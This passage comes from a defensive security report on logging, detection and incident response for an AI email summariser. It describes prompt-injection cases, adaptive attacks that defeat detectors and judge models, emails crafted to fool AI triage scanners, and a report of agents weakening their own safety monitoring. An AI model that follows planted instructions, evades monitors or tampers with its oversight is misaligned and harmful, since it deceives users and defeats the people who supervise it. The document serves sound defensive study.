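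The best argument for keeping text is that an investigator cannot detect a false summary from metadata. In Gibney's test, the metadata would have looked much the same for the clean and the injected email, with one message in, no tool calls and one summary out. A tool call that an attacker has steered is nearly as hard to recognise. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. This is true of a log of calls, but an investigator may still find the instruction if the firm has also kept the text the model read.

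Redaction can destroy the same evidence. If the harness replaced all amounts and account numbers with asterisks before storing a summary, nobody could later show that the summary contained a false amount.

The argument against keeping text is that the log becomes a second copy of the company's mail, including messages about illness, pay and disputes. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that showing this data to every administrator who can open the general audit log would be a major privacy violation, and that an attacker with one administrator's account could harvest it. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) also relays a legal warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show an assistant opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files.

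Stored text can also contain a working attack. The investigator's tools should display it as plain text, and any AI assistant that searches the log should treat it as untrusted.

For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately and putting only references in the spans. The firm can do this by sending metadata to its SIEM and text to the vault, which has its own access rules. An investigator would need an open case to read an entry, and the vault would record each access. Commercial products offer similar controls. For example, Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes storage in which only people with approved roles can read prompts and answers.

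Separate storage also allows different retention periods. If the firm kept full records for 30 days and only metadata for the rest of the year, it would need about 29 GB instead of 146 GB. But 30 days may be too short. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, so a company checking that whole period would have needed at least four months of text.

The mail archive can fill part of this gap. If the archive still holds the email, the investigator can find it by its message ID, run it through the version of the cleaner in use at the time and compare the hash with the one in the log. Summaries exist only in the log, so the firm may want to keep them longer than inputs. Once an investigation begins, the firm should suspend deletion for the sessions involved.

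### Activity outside the company's view

Isolation can also hide activity from the security team. Many companies rely on EDR, software that monitors processes and files on each computer for signs of attack. Anthropic reports that customers' security teams asked why their EDR could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears to software on the host as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

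If the firm's spreadsheet sandbox uses a microVM, it has the same blind spot. The harness can reduce it by recording the program before it runs, the hash of every file that enters or leaves, and whether the host stopped the program at the time limit. Monitoring software inside the virtual machine would capture more detail, but hostile code that took control of the machine could falsify the software's reports.

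A company can also log model traffic at a gateway. Snowflake's gateway records every model or tool call that passes through it, and developers only have to point their software at its address. Wang points out that a gateway cannot record local tool work or calls that bypass it. Egress rules can block direct calls to model providers, but local work still needs logging in the harness.

With a hosted assistant such as Copilot, the supplier runs the harness and writes the log. Microsoft lists the common fields in a Copilot audit record, including the activity, the type of AI application and the category of app the employee used. A customer cannot add the hash of the model's input or the version of its instructions to these records.

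Office 365 for IT Pros found the text of Copilot interactions, some of it encoded, in compliance records in the user's mailbox. It also mentions an API that supplies the interaction history. An investigator may therefore have to combine several sources and still not learn exactly what the model read. A company choosing a hosted assistant should ask the supplier which records can be used to answer each of the seven questions.

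### The Copilot audit gap

A supplier's log can also be wrong. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging which file it had used. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, a user could cause this on purpose by asking Copilot not to link to the file. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. Either way, a departing employee could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving the usual evidence.

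Korman discovered by accident that the log was unreliable while testing a Pistachio feature that depended on it. This suggests that ordinary requests could also trigger the fault. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the fault. According to Pistachio, the full fix was planned for 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not issue a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws, because it issued these only for "critical" flaws in services that it updates itself. On 14 August, it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers.

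Redmond tested the fix a few days later by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to or citing it. The audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. This was a single test, but it supports Microsoft's claim to have fixed the fault.

Updating the service could not restore the missing file names, and customers who did not know about the fault had no reason to doubt their older logs. Nobody has published a count of the affected records, so the evidence does not establish Korman's claim that most customers' logs are probably incomplete. But Korman is right that customers needed to know, because some use these logs as legal evidence or to show who has read medical data.

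The fault also suggests that the list of sources in the firm's own log should come from the software that fetches the files, regardless of what appears in the model's answer. A request about how Copilot should present its answer changed the record of what Copilot had read. An attacker can make such a request too, and the EchoLeak email did tell Copilot not to mention the email.

### Keeping the log out of the component's reach

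The same separation must apply to the log's settings, because a component that can turn off its own logging can hide everything else it does. OpenAI lists tampering with controls and audit records among the failures a company should test for. This can happen without an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

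In the mail assistant, the harness writes the records and the model has no tool that can reach them. The harness sends each record to a separate server as soon as the event occurs, using a credential that can add records but cannot read, change or delete them. The logging settings stay on the host, outside any sandbox. The harness also encodes line breaks in outside text so that a sender cannot use an email to forge a log entry.

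Codex has some of these protections. It ignores telemetry settings in a project's configuration file, so a downloaded project cannot switch off the export or send the events elsewhere. In the default sandbox mode OpenAI documents, the agent's commands also cannot change the user's main configuration file, which is normally outside the project. The developer can still edit that file, and OpenAI's published example puts the telemetry settings among ordinary settings, not among the requirements that users cannot override. The firm should therefore check whether any laptop that runs Codex has stopped sending events.

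The firm also has to decide what happens when the log server is unavailable. Stopping every summary would let a small fault halt the whole service. A reasonable compromise is to let plain summaries continue while the harness stores their records locally, and to suspend mailbox searches and calendar entries until the server returns.

A daily test can show whether the whole system works. The firm sends a test account a harmless external email containing an invented phrase and a request not to cite the message. After the assistant summarises it, a script looks for the message ID in the SIEM, the phrase in the vault and the matching request in the proxy's log. The script can also compare totals. On a day with 50,000 summaries, the proxy's log should contain at least 50,000 requests to the model provider, and the SIEM should hold one record for each summary.

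## Detecting attacks and responding to them

A complete log is useful only if someone looks at the right records in time. Nobody at the firm can read 50,000 summaries a day, so software has to pick out the few sessions that a person should review.

### Signals worth an alert

A good signal is one that attacks produce and ordinary mail rarely does. The firm could start with five:

| Signal | Where the firm finds it | Usual harmless cause | Response |
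|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email | The cleaner's record of what it removed | Preview lines in newsletters | Count it, but don't alert on it alone |
| A link or figure in the summary that the visible email lacks | A comparison of the two texts | A reformatted date, or a total the model calculated | Show the employee the original and queue a review |
| A refused tool or network call | Harness and proxy logs | A fault after an update | Alert, urgently if the session should have no tools |
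| A search unrelated to the request | The search terms beside the employee's request | An unusual synonym | Alert if the session also read external mail |
| A planted marker string outside its folder | Proxy logs, calendar entries and other people's summaries | A colleague who forwarded the decoy | Call the person on duty |

Hidden text by itself is a weak sign that a message contains instructions to an AI. Microsoft (2026) wrote a rule that searched email for a range of invisible Unicode characters known to carry hidden instructions to AI models. The first version repeatedly matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. The corrected rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The sampled messages contained no instructions to an AI. A phishing campaign was using the characters to split words such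 as "funding" so that mail filters would not recognise the words.

Comparing a summary with its email requires an independent copy of the visible text. In Gibney's test, the false amount was in the text the model received, so comparing the summary with that text would not have caught it. If the cleaner misses a styling trick, its output will also contain the hidden text. The firm can instead run text recognition on an image of the displayed message, which is too slow for all its mail but practical when a summary contains payment details. This check can't detect a false figure that the attacker wrote in visible text.

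The marker strings are called canaries, and the phrase Anthropic's staff added to their Slack thread was one. The firm could put a decoy message in several mailboxes, each with a different invented contract number, and search for those numbers everywhere else. A match identifies the mailbox the data came from.

Canaries cause few false alarms, but they reveal only attacks that take the decoy. The attacker may encode the stolen text, so the search for it should also cover common encodings such as base64. The firm needs a proxy that decrypts encrypted web requests before it can search their contents.

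### Why repeated failures matter

An attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works, and each attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. David C therefore recommends detecting and responding to failed tool and API calls, which could reveal an attack early. Permiso's and Radware's researchers both needed several versions before their attacks worked. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

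The firm should group failures by the sender's domain, the wording and any outside address in the message, over weeks as well as minutes. One refused calendar invitation may be a fault, but four in a fortnight, all to addresses at the same new domain, deserve an investigation. Microsoft's security product, Defender, similarly raises alerts for injection attempts against Copilot that involve a risky user, network address or session. For attacks by email, the sender's history is probably more informative, because the employee has done nothing unusual.

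Some failed attacks don't produce a refused call. The model may ignore the attacker's instruction, or mention it in the summary, as Gemini did when Breen repeated the hidden-text demonstration. The firm can search summaries for such warnings at almost no cost.

An attacker can also buy an account for a commercial assistant and refine the attack there, so the first message the firm receives may be the finished version. Testing an attack against the firm's own harness is harder, because the attacker cannot see its rules or its answers.

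### Inspecting content before or after the model reads it

Anthropic inspects the results of tool calls before they enter the model's context, because a successful attack appears in the log only as an authorised call. It acknowledges that this is imperfect and adds delay. A small, fast model can serve as the classifier to limit the delay.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined reliable protection, usefulness and low delay. Filters that only examine text were efficient but not robust against sophisticated attacks. Running an agent with some of the defences that monitor its actions cost up to three times as much as running it undefended.

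Email has an advantage because the firm can inspect a message when it arrives, before anyone is waiting for a summary. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced a feature for customers on its higher-priced plans that quarantines messages identified with high confidence as prompt injections. It is on by default. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that early inspection helps because Microsoft's search service indexes hidden text along with the rest of a message, and Copilot can then retrieve that text when it answers a later question.

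Later review still has advantages. The reviewer can see the summary, the tool calls and the copies of the message that other employees received, none of which existed when the message arrived. The firm can also search old mail for an attack it has just learned about. False alarms also do less harm, because they take up an analyst's time but do not withhold a customer's email. The firm should therefore block messages on arrival only when a detector is very reliable, and use weaker signals for later review.

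### How well current detectors work

A detector gives each text a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. To obtain harmless examples, Liu ran the benchmarks' correct tool calls without a language model and recorded the results. The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and the last three use a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the benchmark being tested.

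| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
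| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The share of blocked tasks is higher than the share of flagged results because a task often needs several tool calls, and one false alarm can stop the whole task. PIGuard, for instance, flagged a message that only confirmed a password update.

PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks in Liu's test. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases that used those attacks and 55.8% of the cases that used attacks absent from that data. Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs that have the same form as their training data. For a company that processes email, a high score on another kind of text is therefore weak evidence that a detector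 will work well.

Liu also tested general-purpose models as judges, giving each the user's request and a tool result. One judge detected 69% of one group of code attacks in BIPIA but only 1% of the attacks that changed how the model answered the user's own question. This judge was prompted to check for unwanted actions, which may explain the gap. A judge for a summariser should also be prompted to check for instructions that alter the summary.

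Results on email summaries are worse. None of nine detectors had both low false-alarm and low miss rates on the email-summary task in *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long inputs. Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack but flagged 95% of the harmless inputs. The original Prompt Guard flagged only 1% of the harmless inputs but missed 98% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caused almost no false alarms in Liu's agent tests, so the length and form of the input probably affect error rates a great deal.

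Mail about security is especially likely to cause false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the best detector that met the benchmark's accuracy requirement flagged 22.6% of harmless texts containing security vocabulary, so the firm's own phishing warnings could trigger the detector.

The wording of a judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of detector. Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four prompts for one judge. The judge caught 11% of indirect injections with the most cautious prompt, with 1.4% false alarms, and 93% with the most aggressive, with 18.9% false alarms. The aggressive prompt asked the model to act as a security analyst, and the judge then flagged 91.1% of the harmless BIPIA emails.

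Running several detectors and alerting when any of them fires increases false alarms. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that the combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors flagged different harmless texts.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means at 50,000 messages

Suppose five of the firm's 50,000 daily messages are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms. It produces

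5 × 0.95 = 4.75 real alerts

49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500 false alerts

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is then 4.75 ÷ 504.7, or about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, the firm would spend roughly 42 hours of work every day reviewing alerts to find fewer than five attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would produce five false alerts, and about half of all alerts would be real.

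Five attacks a day may be too high an estimate for ordinary mail. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages. That is about eight per million addresses, or 0.4 per 50,000. The table shows how the lower rate affects precision.

| Attacks per day | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
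|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 4.75 | 500 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.38 | 500 | 0.08% |
| 0.4 | 0.01% | 0.38 | 5 | 7% |

The web figure is only a rough guide to email. The search missed any attack with unfamiliar wording, and site operators planted about 80% of the injections themselves, often to deter or identify AI crawlers. IT Brew reports that Luke Wescott, of the email security company Sublime, saw "a few dozen" unique cases of hidden text in emails in one week, but it doesn't give the total number of messages. A targeted campaign could send the firm hundreds of attacks in a day. The low average mainly shows that on most days nearly every alert from a general classifier will be false.

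Nobody has shown that a current classifier can reach a false-alarm rate of 0.01% on business mail. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the 1,872 harmless results from Liu's two agent benchmarks, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.16%, or 80 false alerts a day. To support a claim of 0.01%, the firm would need about 30,000 harmless messages in a row without a false alarm. It receives more than that in a day, so it can run the test itself, provided someone checks the messages the detector flags.

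Narrow rules can keep the false-alarm rate low. Khodayari and colleagues used phrases that matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 were false alarms, often tutorials or articles about prompt injection. That is less than one false alarm per 100,000 web addresses checked. But an attacker can avoid the phrases by rewording the message.

The firm can also require two signals before it alerts anyone. If a classifier and the check for unsupported figures each flagged 1% of harmless messages, independently of each other, both would flag only 0.01% of them. If each also independently caught 95% of attacks, requiring both would catch about 90%. In practice an odd newsletter may trigger both, and some attacks will trigger only one, so the firm has to measure the combined rates on its own mail.

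When Google searched the web for prompt injections in early 2026, it first matched known phrases, then had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place in the document, and finally had people check the results. Google found little sophistication in the injections, but the number of malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The firm should therefore repeat its own count of injections regularly.

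### When a model triages the alerts

Security teams increasingly have a language model read each alert and suggest what to do. OpenAI's triage agent reads Codex logs when endpoint software reports something unusual. OpenAI says the agent examines the original request, tool calls and network decisions, then passes its analysis to the security team for review.

A model that judges suspicious emails has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to influence the verdict. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text directed language models to classify it as benign. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, June 2026) describes a real phishing campaign whose emails contained text that imitated browser data and an AI's own reasoning. Sublime,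 where Scholten and Filar work, says its product still identified the emails as malicious.

Bertiger and Wescott, also at Sublime, found that attackers usually hide harmless text in a phishing email, such as a shop's newsletter or part of a romance novel, to make the message look benign. This text contains no instructions for a detector to find. Wescott told IT Brew that he had not seen the method work.

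An attacker may also try to exhaust the triage model. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing email with hidden text that asked for extremely long, many-sided reasoning. The researcher who found it could not be certain of the text's purpose, but it is still sensible to limit the time and tokens the model can use on each alert and to send any alert that reaches the limit to a person.

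Filar and Luthra describe how Sublime restricts its triage agent. The agent has read-only tools, and the software marks each email's subject, body, links and attachments as untrusted. If the agent's confidence is too low, it returns "unknown" and an analyst reviews the message. Sublime tests new models and prompts against a collection of real injection emails. It also plans to add a circuit breaker that pauses the agent if its pattern of decisions becomes abnormal.

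These are sensible controls, but marking text as untrusted only lowers the chance of a successful attack, and permissions matter more. Filar, in *Secure-by-Design Agents*, explains that Sublime relies on a separate authorisation layer, which checks whether a request has permission however persuasive the injected text was. The firm should limit its triage model's verdicts in the same way. The model may raise an alert's priority and gather evidence, but it should have no permission to close an alert or release a quarantined message. If the volume of alerts makes some automatic closing unavoidable, an analyst should review a random sample of the closed alerts every day.

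### Responding to an incident

An alert may concern an attempt that a control blocked or an attack that had an effect. OpenAI recommends judging severity by what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments may be exposed. If the calendar server refused an invitation, the firm can add the attempt to its records and look for similar ones. If the invitation went out with a canary in it, the team should take these steps:

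1. **Stop the task.** The harness ends the session and any program running in its sandbox. It also pauses every other session that has read the same message.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** This is a separate step because a token may still work after the task has ended, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way. The team revokes every token issued for the task, then tries each one to confirm that the mail and calendar servers refuse it.
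3. **Contain the destination.** The proxy blocks the outside address for all sessions, and the mail server quarantines every copy of the message. If the data left through a calendar invitation, the team also disables that function, because the proxy sees only a connection to the firm's own calendar server.
4. **Check stored memory.** Anthropic warns that an injection in a product's memory, a workspace or the saved state of a scheduled agent loads again each time the agent starts. The team looks for anything the session wrote, including calendar entries and notes, and removes it before another session can read it.
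5. **Establish what left.** The invitation and the proxy's records show what certainly left. Everything the model read during the session is the most that could have left through it. If the proxy recorded only the size of an encrypted upload, that size narrows the range.

The harness can carry out some of this automatically. OpenAI advises limiting automated response to narrow containment actions that the company has approved in advance. Ending one session and revoking its tokens would qualify, but disabling an employee's account or deleting mail would not, because a false alarm would do serious damage.

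An attack on a plain summary needs a different response, since the session had no tools and no tokens for other systems. The team finds everyone who received a summary of the message, sends them the original and asks whether they acted on the false summary. If the summary gave a wrong account number, the team should first call whoever can stop the payment.

Before the service resumes, the team repairs the control that failed and adds the attack message to its test collection. The procedure should already list who may approve the restart.

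### A drill with pass criteria

OpenAI recommends running drills for attempted transfers of sensitive data and compromised tools before giving agents broad autonomy. For the data-transfer drill, the firm sets up a copy of the assistant with test mailboxes and switches off the rule against inviting outside guests, which would otherwise stop the attack before anyone had to respond. The attack email asks the assistant to find a decoy message and send its canary to a test address in a calendar invitation. The harness replays prepared tool calls, so the drill works whether or not the model obeys the email.

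Like Gibney, the organisers fix the outcomes in advance and include a clean email for comparison. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | The team passes if |
|---|---|
| Alert | An alert identifies the session and the message within 5 minutes, and the clean email causes none |
| Triage | A person sees the alert, although the attack email also asks for a benign verdict |
| Stop | The session ends within 15 minutes of the alert, while other test users still get summaries |
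| Revoke | Both servers refuse the old tokens when a tester tries them directly |
| Contain | A new session cannot send anything to the test address, and no test mailbox still contains the email |
| Memory | The team finds a note that the session left in the calendar before another session reads it |
| What left | The team's list matches what the test address received |
| Resume | The named manager approves the restart only after the calendar server refuses an outside guest again |

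In the second drill, the organisers announce that an update lets the mailbox-search connector send messages. The team passes if it disables the connector within 15 minutes, confirms that the connector's tokens no longer work, and keeps plain summaries running.

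## What remains when the model's own output carries the attack

Both drills rehearse attacks that use a tool, so a server can refuse the call and a log can show it. A summariser can do harm without any tool, by giving an employee a false summary. The sandbox doesn't block the summary, because summarising is the model's permitted job, and the log records it as a success. The employee then acts on it with their own authority.

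### Three attacks that look like normal work

The false invoice amount in Gibney's test is the simplest case. An accounts clerk reads the summary, sees a plausible figure and prepares a payment. The clerk has permission to do that, and the assistant had permission to show the summary.

In the second case, the summary tells the reader to run a command. Criminals already use a trick called ClickFix, in which a web page or email gives people steps to "fix" a computer problem, and the steps install malicious software. In 2025, the security company CloudSEK showed that a summariser can pass on such steps. Its test page had harmless visible text about medical research. Hidden text repeated the steps dozens of times, and a separate hidden instruction directed the summariser to output only those steps. CloudSEK calls the repetition "prompt overdose", because the copies crowd out the visible text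 in the model's input.

The attack worked on Sider.ai, a commercial browser assistant, and on a summariser extension that CloudSEK built. Most summaries contained only the attacker's steps. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* notes that the summariser sometimes mixed these steps with the visible text, which might have made a reader suspicious. CloudSEK used a harmless command, gave no exact success rate and did not test whether people would follow the steps.

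The third case is a permitted tool call with a wrong argument, such as the false meeting date that even CaMeL would let through. The manager confirms the calendar entry because the summary gives the same false date.

The firm's controls would respond to the three attacks as follows:

| Control | False amount | Command to run | Wrong meeting day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No code runs | No code runs on the firm's server | No code runs |
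| Egress proxy | Normal requests to the mail server and model provider | The same | The same, plus a normal call to the calendar server |
| Tool policy | No consequential call to check | No consequential call to check | The entry satisfies every rule |
| Display | Shows plain text | Shows plain text | Shows plain text |
| Log | Records a successful summary | Records a successful summary | Also records an entry that the manager confirmed |

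The input cleaner can stop all three attacks if the planted text is hidden. An attacker can get past it with visible text, such as a note below a long quoted conversation that few people scroll down to read.

The command also has to run on the employee's own computer. Endpoint software may recognise it, and the firm can prevent most employees from running commands. CloudSEK suggests searching for known command patterns, including encoded ones. The firm could search the assistant's summaries in this way, withhold any that contain a command, and show the original email instead. Few employees outside the IT department receive commands by email, so this should cause few false alarms.

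### Comparing the summary with the email

Gibney recommends cross-checking a summary against its source. Ordinary code can do this for values with a recognisable form, such as amounts, dates and account numbers. The code extracts these values from the summary and from the visible email, converts them to a common format and flags any value that appears only in the summary. It would have caught the false amount and the false date in Gibney's test, provided it read only the email's visible text.

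This check does not test meaning. Suppose an email says, "The total is EUR 8,400. Please pay the deposit of EUR 2,100 by 14 December." If the summary says that EUR 8,400 is due by 14 December, the code does not flag it, because every value in the summary also appears in the email.

The code can also look for values that the summary leaves out. The genuine deadline was missing from all ten injected summaries in Gibney's test, so this check would have given a second warning. But a good summary leaves out many details, so flagging every missing number would produce too many alarms. The firm could limit the check to payment amounts, due dates and account numbers. The check would still miss omissions that don't involve numbers, such as a missing sentence in which a supplier cancels an order.

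Another option is to show the relevant part of the email beside the summary. The software, not the model, should choose what to quote, because planted text could lead the model to pick a misleading sentence. For example, the software could print every visible sentence that contains an amount or a date. The clerk could then see that EUR 2,100 was the deposit, which the comparison of values missed. This works only if the clerk reads the quotation, which takes up some of the time the summary saved.

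Neither method helps when the visible email contains the lie, because an accurate summary will repeat it.

### A second model can be misled too

A second model can compare meanings, so it might detect that the summary confuses the deposit with the total. But it has to read the same email, so the attacker can include text that targets the checker as well as the summariser.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that evaded MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to planted text. The attack included a note telling automated systems to disregard the planted instructions if they were processing the text for a summary. The agent then made the harmful call only in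 the first run, so MELON found no match.

Data Sentinel, another of the defences they tested, instructs a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the email or other outside text. If the model fails, Data Sentinel treats the text as hostile. The successful attacks changed the meaning of the task without stopping the detector from repeating the key. In one example, the user asked whether a text was positive or negative, and planted wording redefined the question so that the model answered whether the text was spam. An email could similarly redefine "amount due" in a sentence that looks like ordinary business writing.

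A checker is still worth having for ordinary mistakes and unsophisticated attacks. The firm should give it only the visible email and the summary, and restrict its answer to "supported", "unsupported" or "unsure". A checker model from a different developer may also be less likely to repeat the summariser's mistake. But the firm should never skip another check because the checker answered "supported". Anthropic warns of a related error in systems with several models, where developers trust one model's output more than the raw text because it came from their own system.

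### Confirmation through another channel, and training

The clerk can call the supplier to check a new account number before paying. This catches a false number whether it came from planted text, a model's mistake or an intruder in the supplier's mailbox. The telephone number has to come from the firm's own records, since an attacker can also put a telephone number in the summary, as in the Gemini demonstration. Calls take time, so the firm would reserve them for new bank details and large payments. For an important meeting, the manager could ask the supplier to confirm the day in a separate message.

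Training employees to recognise a manipulated summary is much less promising, because Gibney's ten injected summaries showed readers no signs of manipulation. Training works better when it teaches a rule about an action, such as never running a command that a summary suggests. People will sometimes break such rules, as one employee did by pasting a stranger's prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The firm can enforce some rules in software. For example, its payment form could require the clerk to enter the amount from the original invoice.

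### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

These checks would matter less if models reliably ignored planted instructions. For most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, the original evaluations found almost no successful attacks. Those evaluations used fixed sets of known attacks, or automated attack methods not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks instead. An adaptive attacker works in a loop, proposing some attacks, scoring the results, keeping the most promising ones and using them to write better versions. The team ran this loop in four ways:

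- Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to find changes to the text that make an attack more effective.
- Reinforcement learning trains another model to write attacks, with higher rewards for those that come closer to success.
- Search methods keep a pool of attacks and have a model rewrite the best ones.
- Human red-teaming relies on people's ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

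For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to work. The table shows results for eight of the ten defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
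| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Classify text as hostile or harmless | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as hostile or harmless | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how MELON worked |

With the benchmark's fixed attacks, the success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%. The attacks also defeated Data Sentinel and the training-based defence StruQ in every case tested. The other two defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and 98% and 100% of the attacks on them succeeded.

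On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Many successful attacks looked harmless. One was a statement that company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a particular file.

The attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the firm would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and against the classifiers their search method received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not what resources that would take. All twelve defences depend on how a model behaves or classifies text, so the results are not evidence against ordinary software that refuses a forbidden tool call. They do mean that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined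 attacker.

### Why 100 attempts are not 100 coin tosses

If every attack on Claude Opus 4.7 had an independent 0.1% chance, the rate Anthropic reported for single attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

That is higher than the 5–6% Anthropic reported for 100 adaptive attempts. Rounding alone could explain the gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would give about 5.4%. But rounding cannot explain the results for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% single-attempt rate would give about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

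The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-70 chance of success in 7 of 100 scenarios and no chance in the other 93. The average single-attempt rate is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 5.3% of the scenarios. Further attempts mostly repeat successes in the weak scenarios or failures in the strong ones. However, an attacker who learns from failures can make later attempts more effective.

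The same reasoning applies to the firm's mail. Anthropic's September system card points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. The same model reads every copy with the same instructions, so the attempts are not independent. If the email works once, it will probably work against many recipients. The firm should therefore expect successful attacks to arrive in clusters, even if the yearly average is low.

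### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives newer results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with attacks succeeding 9.2% of the time with 15 attempts.

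These figures depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. In July, the figure for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%. In September it was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The tests also differed in other ways, but the new attacks probably explain much of the increase.

Gray Swan also developed a stronger adaptive attacker for coding tasks. It optimised the attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios. The table shows the results with and without probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. All three models used extended reasoning.

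| Model | Successful attempts | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but protected only two more scenarios. They would do little to stop an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying. Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than a real attack, because real attackers don't know the exact deployment and repeated attempts may expose them.

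In this test, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came from answers by Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety filter flags a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company therefore needs to know which model produced each answer, and the field in the firm's log that records the responding model could help show this.

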